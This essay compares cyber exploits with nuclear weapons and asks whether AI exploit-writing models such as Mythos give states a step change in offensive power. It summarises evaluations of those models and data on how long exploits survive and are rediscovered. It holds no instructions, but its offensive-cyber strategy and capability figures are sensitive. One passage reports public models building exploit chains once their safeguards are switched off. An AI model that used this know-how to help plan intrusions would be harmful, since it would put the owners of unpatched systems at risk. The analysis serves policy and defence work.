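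Exploits add to a state's power more gradually than nuclear weapons do. A state can do harm without using any zero-days, as Russia's hackers did when they caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. One zero-day might give access to a particular mail server, or it might be one link in a chain of exploits against a phone and useless without the others. Ten might make up two or three complete chains. Stuxnet used four against one enrichment plant. A thousand could let a state reach far more organisations, provided it also had the operators, implants and knowledge of its targets to use them. Otherwise most would go unused while software makers fixed the flaws.

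Offensive cyber capability does have some small steps, such as when finding the last missing link makes a worthless exploit chain work. A reserve of exploits can also produce something like a step. Suppose, for illustration, that each exploit for a certain network has an independent 30 percent chance of still working on the day of a crisis. With n exploits, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30 percent for one exploit and 97 percent for ten, after which more exploits add almost nothing.

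But a rival has thousands of networks that matter, and they run different software. To be equally sure of getting into 100 of them, the state might need 1,000 exploits, and each additional network would bring a further gain. Across a whole country, these small steps add up to a gradual increase in capability. The increase is steeper when many networks use the same software, since one exploit may open them all, although one patch can then close them all.

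### The two weapons compared

Nye argues that nuclear destruction varies in degree, but even the least of it lies above a dramatic threshold, whereas cyber destruction can come in small doses spread over time. For example, a state can use a cyberattack to erase one file or black out one district for an hour.

Krepinevich (2012) makes the fullest comparison in *Cyber Warfare*. He was then president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank in Washington. The table combines his points and Nye's with the more recent cases.

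| Property | Nuclear warhead | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Destructiveness | One can destroy a city, and many can destroy a society | Ranges from a copied file to a wide blackout; victims can often restore their systems |
| Visibility | An explosion is unmistakable, and a state can parade a missile without disabling it | Works best unseen, and may stop working once revealed |
| Reuse | Works once, but others of the same design still work | Works repeatedly until someone finds it, after which every copy may fail |
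| Dependence on the target | Works on almost any city or base | Works only on certain products, versions and settings |
| Defence | Little can stop a large missile attack | Defenders can patch, disconnect or switch to manual control |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants to make them | Skilled people, time and knowledge of the target |
| Ease of copying | Each needs its own fissile material | A copy takes seconds and costs almost nothing |
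| Attribution | Early warning and forensics usually identify the attacker | Often slow and uncertain |

Krepinevich finds that nuclear and cyber weapons both favour the attacker and leave very little time to respond. A Soviet missile needed less than half an hour to reach the United States, and an implant already in place can act almost at once. He concludes that a cyber campaign could bring "extreme misfortune" on a country, through repeated disruption and the cost of rebuilding its systems, but could not ruin it as a nuclear war would.

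He thinks air power in the 1930s is a closer comparison. People had seen bombers in smaller wars and made startling claims about them, but no major power had yet used its full air force against another. He suspects that a massive cyber attack on an advanced country would resemble the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, in which damage built up over months and years.

Offensive cyber capability depends on the target, which is the strongest objection to calling it a step function. Nuclear planners mainly have to find targets, but cyber planners also have to notice when a target installs a new operating system or replaces its control equipment, because their exploits may then fail. A state could therefore cross a threshold and later fall back below it without losing any weapons. How fast that happens depends on how long its exploits keep working.

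There is also no clear line between using and not using cyber weapons. States constantly break into one another's networks, and an intrusion to copy data can look just like one to plant a destructive program. In *A cyber SIOP?*, Long applies the structure of the American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, to hacking. He describes limited, selected and major options, and gives Stuxnet as an example of the limited scale. He also wants planners to decide whether an effect should last hours, days or weeks. The nuclear plan had limited options too, but even the smallest meant setting off a nuclear weapon.

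Cyberattacks are still harder to attribute than nuclear attacks, but the difference has narrowed since 2012, when Krepinevich wrote that even large investigations had not produced "smoking gun" evidence against a sophisticated attacker. The United States has since charged named Russian officers over the Ukrainian blackouts.

In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a 2017 collection of historical analogies, Perkovich and Levite argue that much of an analogy's value lies in finding where it fails. Miller's chapter, *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?*, contrasts how the two technologies arrived. The atomic bomb appeared in August 1945 as a finished weapon that one country held, and the destruction of two cities showed what it could do. Computer networks grew over decades out of a little-known research project and spread mainly because civilians found them useful.

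Miller also doubts that nuclear deterrence applies to cyber attacks. It developed between two states that were about equally exposed and knew who would be attacking them. North Korea depends on computers much less than the United States does, so a threat to its networks may not frighten it. Nobody knows how much cyber damage a government would find unacceptable. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, adds that nuclear deterrence has to prevent every attack, whereas no state expects to prevent every intrusion. He still thinks states can deter some intrusions, for example by having good defences or trading so much with a rival that an attack would hurt both.

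### The argument that AI models are the step

All of these works predate AI models that write exploits. Such a model doesn't share some of the weaknesses in the table. When a defender finds and fixes one flaw, the model's owner can use the model to look for another. DeSombre Bernsen compares zero-days with enriched uranium, and in that comparison the model would be the enrichment plant. A state might therefore gain a lasting advantage from a supply of exploits, even though each one works only for a short time.

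Krishnan writes that the most powerful hacking tools used to take years to leak from intelligence agencies and spread. Mythos can produce working exploits for people without security training, and Anthropic expects others to match it within six to 18 months. Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all and get each fix through procurement, certification and regulatory approval. If such models spread beyond governments, they would undermine the American doctrine of persistent engagement, which relies on constant operations inside rivals' networks and assumes that the rivals are states.

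Krishnan knows that earlier scholars warned against this kind of reasoning, arguing that attackers succeed mostly because defences are badly run and that hacking rarely decides political outcomes. He replies that these warnings applied before Mythos but no longer do. But his evidence is about how quickly a model finds and exploits flaws, which bears much more on the argument about defences than on the one about political outcomes.

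His argument also weakens the nuclear comparison. Nuclear weapons give a state power over others partly because so few states have them. If nearly anyone can get a model like Mythos, everyone becomes easier to hurt, but it is less clear that any one state gains leverage over the rest. The exceptions would be states and groups that depend little on computers, since they could attack without fearing a similar attack in return.

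Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, worries about a model that only one side has. In a June speech in Beijing, reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. He complained that American organisations could use it to scan China's systems while China could not even examine it. He argued that a Chinese equivalent would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" like that between nuclear states.

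Zhou sells cyber defence, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. His analogy also skips a step between finding flaws in American software, which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos could do, and deterring Washington. China would still have to convince Washington that an attack would bring serious damage, and so would face the usual problem of losing exploits by revealing them. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos, also protects some Chinese users, because anyone in China who installs its partners' fixes for Firefox or Linux is safer. Zhou's argument is stronger for software that only China uses, which gets no such help.

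Ben Buchanan agrees with Krishnan about the technology but not about the strategy. In the ChinaTalk interview he calls Mythos by far the best automated system for finding and exploiting flaws, yet says it doesn't change the basic character of cyber operations. He would expect a state with Mythos to use it for spying or pre-positioning. Michael Sulmeyer suggests that, of the steps in an operation, AI may help most with staying inside a network unnoticed and least with producing the final effect. If so, it would help espionage more than coercion, which depends on the final effect. But he thinks Mythos could give Ukraine an advantage if Russia had nothing like it.

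A sudden rise in what AI models can do would be a step for states if models below some threshold gave a state little, models above it gave a great deal, and later models added little more. If each new model kept adding a lot, the rise would be part of a steep curve, and no single model would mark a threshold. In either case, the first country with such a model may have only a short lead, until others have a similar one.

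### What the tests measured

Krishnan writes that Mythos turns known vulnerabilities into working exploits 72.4 percent of the time. The figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, where it is the result of a much narrower test. According to the summary *Firefox 147*, Anthropic took 50 categories of crash in that version of the browser and gave each model five tries at each, or 250 tries per model. Full success required an exploit that ran the model's own code and copied a secret to another directory. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials (72.4 percent), and Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, succeeded in two (0.8 percent).

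The test didn't require Mythos to find the flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found them and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. It also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an intruder can reach. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes this in a footnote, and reports that in separate work Mythos wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox. So 72.4 percent is a good measure of one skill under easy conditions, not the chance that Mythos can break into a real computer.

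Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a simple crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program at tier 5.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test closer to a real operation, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

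All three tests recorded both partial and complete success, and the size of the jump depends on which of the two one looks at.

| Test | Partial success, Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | Complete success, Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | 15.2% → 84.0% of trials with any success | 0.8% → 72.4% |
| Open-source projects | about 250–275 → 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | 0 → 10 programs fully controlled |
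| 32-step network attack | 16 → 22 steps on average | 0 → 3 of 10 attempts |

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose that writing an exploit takes five steps, a number chosen for illustration, and that every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 38 percent of the time will finish 0.8 percent of its exploits. A model that gets each step right 94 percent of the time will finish 73 percent. The second model is about two and a half times as reliable at each step, but it finishes around 90 times as many exploits. Steady progress can therefore look like a leap when a test counts only finished exploits.

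The leap is still real. A half-finished exploit is no use to an attacker, so a model that finishes most exploits is far more useful than one that finishes almost none. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's ability a "step-change" over earlier models, which is a fair description of its exploit writing. Krishnan uses the same phrase for a larger change, in how states can coerce one another.

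The second claim follows from the first only if a model can carry out whole operations against targets that defend themselves. In the British test, the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and incurred no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

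Mythos Preview failed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which is an attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of the model finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Cooling Tower is the more relevant test for anyone who wants to threaten a power grid, and the best success rate on it rose from zero to 30 percent within about a month.

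### A step or a steep curve

A single comparison with Opus 4.6 can't show whether Mythos Preview broke with the earlier trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 cyber tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

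Seven months is a large jump for one model, but the old trend would have reached the same level before the end of 2026. The first atomic bombs were far more than seven months ahead of ordinary explosives. Epoch AI also mentions the sceptics' argument that the release of GPT-5.5, which was close in skill to an early version of Mythos Preview, did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is weak evidence against a threshold at that level, since attackers need time to adopt new tools.

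The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations and found that the total was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to people looking for flaws, so the increase may be due as much to that spending as to more capable AI. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms, though curl's maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools. The security start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos's discoveries. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code, so this is only limited evidence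 that small models could find the flaws on their own.

The AI Security Institute estimates the trend from how much time a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that the institute first thought this time was doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raises the implied annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to nearly six. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then departed so sharply from earlier trends that forecasts became unreliable.

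Steady doubling has no threshold, but a graph of it drawn in any year shows a flat past and a steep present, so readers may mistake the present for a step. Buchanan suggests in the ChinaTalk interview that historians may date the real take-off to Opus 4.6, which found 500 serious vulnerabilities early in 2026, before Mythos appeared.

If capability rose in a step, it should level off afterwards, and results from later models give some support for that. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. On one set of complete attack tasks listed by Epoch AI, the public model Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 percent, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Mythos 5 36.7 percent. Later in the year, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests and substantially beat the new Opus 5 on almost all of them.

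One explanation for the smaller gains is that Mythos Preview had already come close to the maximum score on several tests, leaving little room for improvement. On the attack tasks, where there was plenty of room, Mythos 5 still completed about a quarter more than its predecessor. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to expect a plateau. The results fit a steep curve with an unusually large jump in exploit writing in April 2026 better than they fit a step function. A step function would fit better if new, harder tests that included defenders also showed little improvement from each new model.

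Weaker models are also useful to attackers, which again suggests a slope rather than a step. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on research into how fast Mythos Preview could exploit newly disclosed software flaws. Working from 21 Windows patches, without the source code, the model wrote eight exploit chains that took an ordinary user to full control of the machine. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build such exploits, though fewer. A state with a weaker model would still gain some offensive capability, but less than it would from the best one.

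### The American monopoly, then and now

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for 49 months, from its first atomic test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027. If that is right, the lead will have lasted between about an eighth and a little over a third as long as the nuclear monopoly. Krishnan considers even this estimate optimistic.

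The estimate covers open models and foreign programmes together. The lead over China would end when a Chinese open model, such as a successor to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, matched Mythos Preview's April results on the same tests. Because anyone can download an open model, the lead over most other countries would end the same day, whereas the Soviet Union's development of nuclear weapons did not give them to countries such as Egypt or Brazil.

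Buchanan thinks rivals may take longer to catch up than people fear. In the ChinaTalk interview, he says that Mythos seems to have needed an enormous amount of computing power and that American limits on chip exports will hold rivals back for a while, though he won't say how long. Chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. The comparison is imperfect because a thief who copied a finished model would need chips only to run it, not to train it.

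Running the model also costs little by the standards of weapons programmes. Carlini and colleagues report that one Linux exploit, which gave an ordinary user full control, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. They add that Anthropic had not set out to give the model these skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Any country that builds a good enough model for ordinary business is therefore likely to get them too.

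A rival can also use someone else's AI model, whereas the Soviet Union had spies in the American nuclear programme but could not use an American bomb. The undergraduates in China who hunted for zero-days in network appliances used Anthropic's Claude.

Even the nuclear monopoly gave the United States less coercive power than one might expect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and Washington responded with an airlift. *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) compared the demands made by nuclear and non-nuclear states and found that the nuclear states did not get their way more often. Nuclear weapons seem to be much better at deterring attacks than at forcing concessions. If nuclear weapons, which were a real step change in capability, help so little in forcing concessions, a lead of several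 months in writing exploits is unlikely to help much either.

A lead on a steep curve also ends differently from a nuclear monopoly. Once the Soviet Union had a bomb and the means to deliver it, the United States could not restore its monopoly by building more bombs. With AI, the leader can stay ahead by producing better models. If the doubling time of 4.7 months holds, a country six months behind can automate tasks about two-fifths as long as those the leader can automate, and a country 18 months behind, about one-fourteenth as long. The follower still gets the capability the leader had a year or so earlier, which is enough to break into any system whose owner has not patched it in the meantime.

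How a state uses a short lead may therefore matter more than how long the lead lasts. It could find and fix flaws, which would leave fewer for later models in other countries to exploit. It could also break into a rival's networks and leave implants there, and some of that access could last for years after the lead ends. Volt Typhoon kept its access to American networks for years without using Mythos.

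## How long an exploit lasts

A government that plans to use an exploit in a crisis needs to know whether the exploit will still work then. Some writers say a cyberweapon works only once, while the best-known study of zero-days put their average life at almost seven years. Both claims can be true because they concern different parts of an exploit's life.

### Three clocks

A flaw stays secret from when someone finds it until the software's maker or the public learns about it. Until then there is no patch, and the exploit works on every machine that runs the affected version.

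The detection clock starts when a state first uses the exploit and stops when someone notices the attack and traces it to the flaw. Hall and Rowe explain in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that a state may be able to use an exploit more than once, because the target has to detect the attack, find the flaw, take the attacker's code apart to learn how to recognise it, and then write and install a patch.

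The patching period runs from the maker's release of a fix until owners have installed it. Some machines never get the fix because nobody maintains them.

Suppose a researcher finds the flaw in our phone's picture-opening code in January 2020 and sells it to a government, which first uses it in March 2022. In October 2022 a victim's phone crashes, an analyst works out why, and the maker issues a patch. By January 2023 nine phones in ten have the patch. Someone could accurately say the exploit lasted 33 months, because the flaw was secret for that long, or seven months, because the exploit was in use for that long before the patch, or three months, because most phones had the patch by then.

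A government building a reserve of exploits cares most about keeping them secret. An intelligence service during an operation cares about avoiding detection, and a criminal gang with no zero-days depends on targets that are slow to patch.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. Groups using BRICKSTORM, an implant for network appliances, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators who find such an intruder may have no record of how it got in, and the exploit can stay secret even after the operation is discovered.

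Criminals often shorten the time their exploits go undetected by demanding money from victims, which spies don't do. Mandiant found that attackers were exploiting a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for running company finances and operations, by August 2025. In September a group sent victims extortion emails, which gave them a strong reason to look for a break-in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

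### Decay at a constant rate

The simplest model of how exploits die is the one physicists use for radioactive atoms:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here S(t) is the share of exploits still alive after t years, and λ is the rate at which they die. The average life is 1/λ. The half-life, the time by which half have died, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 times the average. If the average life is 6.9 years, λ is about 0.145 per year and the half-life is about 4.8 years. At that rate, about 87 percent of exploits survive their first year and 23 percent survive ten years.

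Under the same model, an exploit chain has a shorter average life than any of the flaws it depends on. Suppose a chain needs three flaws, each with an average life of 6.9 years, and the discovery of one doesn't affect the others. The chain fails as soon as any of the three becomes known, so it fails at three times the rate of a single flaw and lasts 2.3 years on average.

A constant rate implies that an exploit which has stayed secret for ten years is exactly as likely to die next year as one found yesterday. The rate is not constant if some flaws are easier to find than others. If half the flaws in a collection are shallow, with an average life of one year, and half are deep, with an average life of ten, the collection at first dies at a rate of 0.55 per year. After three years nearly all the shallow flaws have gone, and the rate has fallen to 0.16. The owner of a real collection should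 therefore expect heavy early losses and trust the old exploits more than the new ones.

The model is also misleading when many exploits stop being useful at once. A new defence in Windows can disable a whole family of techniques in one update, and a leak can expose an agency's entire collection. A state with 100 exploits that all depend on the same weakness in the same product is closer to having one exploit than 100 independent ones. A new way of searching for flaws can also shorten the life of both old and new exploits, and averages from earlier years would then be poor forecasts.

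### The RAND study

The seven-year figure comes from Ablon and Bogart, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The private collection they studied belonged to a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Few outsiders see such collections, because their value depends on secrecy. The researchers checked what had happened to each of the 207 exploits in BUSBY's collection by March 2016.

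| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still unknown to the public, in a product that its maker supported | 66 |
| Still unknown, in a product that no longer got patches | 13 |
| Someone else found it, and a security notice or patch followed | 69 |
| Someone else discussed it publicly, without a security notice | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed it | 8 |
| The maker removed it while rewriting code, apparently without noticing it | 21 |
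| Uncertain | 24 |

To estimate how long flaws stay secret, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or known through someone else's discovery. Many were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown, but leaving them out would have made exploits look shorter-lived than they were. Ablon and Bogart therefore used Kaplan-Meier estimation, a standard method from medical trials that counts each case as a survivor for as long as it has been observed.

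A quarter of the exploits had died within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three-quarters within 9.53 years. The longest-lived exploits were still alive, so Ablon and Bogart estimated the average by assuming a constant death rate to extend the survival curve. They got 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years.

Their observed figures give a rough check on that assumption.

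| Share of exploits dead | Observed | Constant rate, average life 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.51 years | 1.99 years |
| 50 percent | 5.07 years | 4.78 years |
| 75 percent | 9.53 years | 9.57 years |

The model fits well except at the start, when the real exploits died faster than it predicts. A mixture of shallow and deep flaws would produce this gap, but so could chance in a sample this small.

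Exploits probably remained useful against current software for less than the average of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart left out of that average the 21 flaws that disappeared when makers rewrote their code, although the exploit developers they interviewed said that most exploits stopped working this way and that discovery by an outsider was less common. An exploit for such a flaw still works on old versions of the product, but a state cannot use it against a target that has upgraded.

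An exploit may not have to last for years to satisfy its buyers. One team of developers told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy with an exploit that lasted 12 months. The team preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months, so that customers would buy another.

The researchers looked for features that would predict a long life and found none that were statistically significant. Exploits for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, lasted 6.5 years on average, compared with 6.9 for closed software. But so few exploits had died that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Of the few exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, those that died had lasted just under a year and a half on average, perhaps because the seller or another customer also knew about the flaw.

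### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already holds in secret. For example, Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, sat in the code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found it within days of each other in 2014.

To estimate a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the collection every 365 days and discards whatever others have found and disclosed. In the median year, the owner would have discarded 5.76 percent of the exploits. If the owner checked every 90 days, the median loss was 0.87 percent. Over the 14 years, outsiders or BUSBY itself had made about 40 percent of the flaws public.

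In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reached higher figures in the same year. They examined 2,679 records of vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four widely used products. They counted 340 of the records as rediscoveries, meaning that a second, independent party had also reported the flaw.

| Product | Records | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
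| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures correct the rates the three researchers published in July 2017, which were about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. The researchers later found that some of Chrome's supposed duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice, so they checked Chrome's duplicates by hand.

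For Android, 13.9 percent of the flaws were reported a second time within a month and 20.2 percent within three months. RAND's three-month figure was less than 1 percent.

The two teams studied different kinds of flaw. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into working exploits, whereas Herr and his co-authors studied flaws that people had reported to the makers, many of which may have been easier to find and harder to use. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, suggest that this difference matters. Duplicates made up 16.9 percent of its most serious reports but 28.1 percent of those one level down.

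The two studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart recorded a collision only when a flaw in one private collection became public. Herr and colleagues recorded one whenever two people found the same flaw independently, and those people might be hobbyists seeking the same reward. Their count starts with the first report and ends when the maker announces a fix, since few people report a flaw that is already public. It therefore covers the weeks when several people may be trying the same new idea, but not the years when a flaw goes unreported.

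Part of the gap comes from how RAND calculated its figures. If exploits die at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, 13.5 percent of them should die each year. This is more than twice RAND's yearly figure of 5.76 percent and well inside the range that Herr and colleagues found. RAND's yearly figure is lower because it is the median of several uneven years and covers a wider set of exploits than the 127 behind the 6.9-year average. Quoting the two RAND numbers together as a single death rate therefore mixes two calculations.

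Neither team could measure how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw as the government and also keeps it secret, which is what most worries critics of secret stockpiles. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND instead studied how often zero-days become public. Herr and colleagues mention one small clue from the National Security Agency hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2016 and 2017. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, or 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on such a small sample.

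I would treat both studies as historical evidence. Their data end in 2016 and 2017, when people found flaws by reading code or by running programs that fed software random input until it crashed. The studies show that secret flaws could last for years then, which supports the claim that governments could make plans that relied on them.

### Why some cyberweapons last longer than others

Some exploits last much longer than the average and others much less. Max Smeets, a political scientist, tried to explain this variation in *A matter of time* (2018). He calls cyberweapons transitory because their ability to cause harm is temporary, even if the harm itself lasts. Smeets argues that this makes them different in kind as well as degree from other weapons, which also age. When he wrote, the newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old, and the Energy Department had a programme to keep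 them reliable. A similar programme could not keep an exploit working after someone else had fixed the software it depends on.

Smeets offers six propositions about what makes a cyberweapon more or less transitory. They concern the vulnerability, the means of access to it, the payload (the code that does the damage or spying), the attacker and the defender.

A flaw in a chip may outlast one in a program because engineers test whether the chip works as designed and cannot check for everything else it might do. The means of access also matters, since an intruder who tricks an employee into giving up a password can still use that method after a patch comes out. So does the payload, since code that wipes a company's disks attracts attention within minutes, while code that copies files may run unnoticed for months.

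An attacker can make an exploit last by using it sparingly. Smeets cites the Equation Group, hackers who stayed hidden for about 14 years and whom researchers have linked to the National Security Agency. An exploit also lasts longer when defenders are slow to install patches, as when a company has to test each patch first in case it breaks something else.

Smeets concludes that transience favours great powers, presumably because they can afford to keep replacing what they lose. Transience also requires a different kind of budget, since a state that stops paying for cyberweapons will soon have none that work. He suggests that it may also help explain why states use their hacking tools to spy much more often than to destroy things. He did not set out to measure any of these effects, so his account can help compare two exploits but not predict how many months either will last.

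### Stock and flow

A state's position depends on how quickly it finds new exploits as well as on how long each one lasts. Suppose it finds f flaws a year and loses a share λ of its stock. The stock stops growing when losses equal discoveries, that is, when

stock = f/λ = f × average life.

A state that finds 20 flaws a year, about what BUSBY found in a good year, and keeps each for 6.9 years on average will eventually hold about 138. Starting from none, it would have half that number, 69, after 4.8 years.

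If better searching by others cut the average life to six months, the same 20 discoveries a year would support a stock of only 10. The stock would fall from 138 to about 57 after six months and 27 after a year. To keep it at 138, the state would have to find 276 flaws a year, almost 14 times as many as before.

Even then, the two stocks of 138 would not be equally useful. Suppose a state needs a year to study a target and build an implant for it. An exploit with an average life of 6.9 years has an 87 percent chance of surviving that preparation, compared with 14 percent for one with an average life of six months. To be at least 90 percent sure that one exploit will still work after that year, planners would need two of the longer-lived exploits or 16 of the shorter-lived ones, assuming that the exploits fail independently. A short life therefore hurts slow, deliberate operations such as sabotage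 of a power grid much more than it hurts opportunistic spying.

A state's capacity to make exploits can thus outlast any single exploit. That capacity consists of skilled people, their tools and now AI models, and a patch destroys none of them. A state can lose its entire stock of exploits in a year and still be dangerous the year after. Critics are right that exploits perish, but their argument has little bearing on a state that can replace them.

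A state's capacity to find flaws is limited by how many exist, and Ablon and Bogart describe a disagreement about that number. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, believed in 2014 that vulnerabilities were plentiful. The security researcher Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the American government to buy up the market. If Schneier is right, defenders can fix thousands of flaws and still leave a determined state plenty to find, whereas if Geer is right, intensive searching will eventually leave every attacker with nothing to find, even those with excellent models. Low rediscovery rates fit a large supply of flaws, because two searchers would seldom find the same one, but they would also fit a small supply of flaws that are very hard to find.

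### More flaws found, and more left open

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws that people find and report. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

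VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, only about half a percent of the year's total. The rest came from the many other researchers and firms that search code, often with AI tools. This affects how long exploits last, because no single company could halt the search by changing its policy.

Some recently discovered flaws are very old, such as those Mythos found in FreeBSD and OpenBSD. A state that had been holding either one might reasonably have expected it to stay undiscovered, since generations of human reviewers had missed it. Deep flaws like these gave RAND's survival curve its long tail, and a new kind of search could shorten their lifespans the most.

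The CVE count does not show, however, that exploits now last only months. If the death rate of secret exploits rises in proportion to the number of flaws that others report, twice as many reports would halve the average life from 6.9 years to about three and a half. The state in the example would then hold 69 flaws instead of 138. Cutting the average to six months would take 14 times as many reports. The effect could be that large in a few heavily searched products such as Firefox, and close to zero in an obscure industrial controller that nobody has searched with an AI model.

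VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of reported flaws, and Cornelißen notes that this share has stayed steady. Because the number of reported flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, to roughly 1,400 so far in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of July, attackers had exploited about 1 percent of the flaws AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that, for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

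Public exploit code has also grown more slowly than the list of flaws. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with a little over 20,000 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 28,000. Fake exploits written by AI have become common, and many of the entries reviewers reject contain no exploit code.

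Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers found attackers had exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's total is far below the one VulnCheck's percentage implies, so the two companies must be using different criteria, but both show an increase. Google attributed its increase to attackers quickly turning dangerous known flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One of its analysts suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patch with the old code than to look for a new flaw.

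These counts leave out zero-days that have never been detected in use, so they would not show whether a government had used AI to fill a secret stockpile.

### The race to patch

Attackers were getting faster well before Mythos. The average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's account of Google's Mandiant report. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch. For example, if attackers first exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus seven.

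The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw comes under attack a week before its patch. It can also fall because attackers use more zero-days, even if no one exploits patched flaws any faster. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

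A patch doesn't end the attacks either. At least two groups used a zero-day in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, before patches arrived in July 2025, and three more groups used it afterwards.

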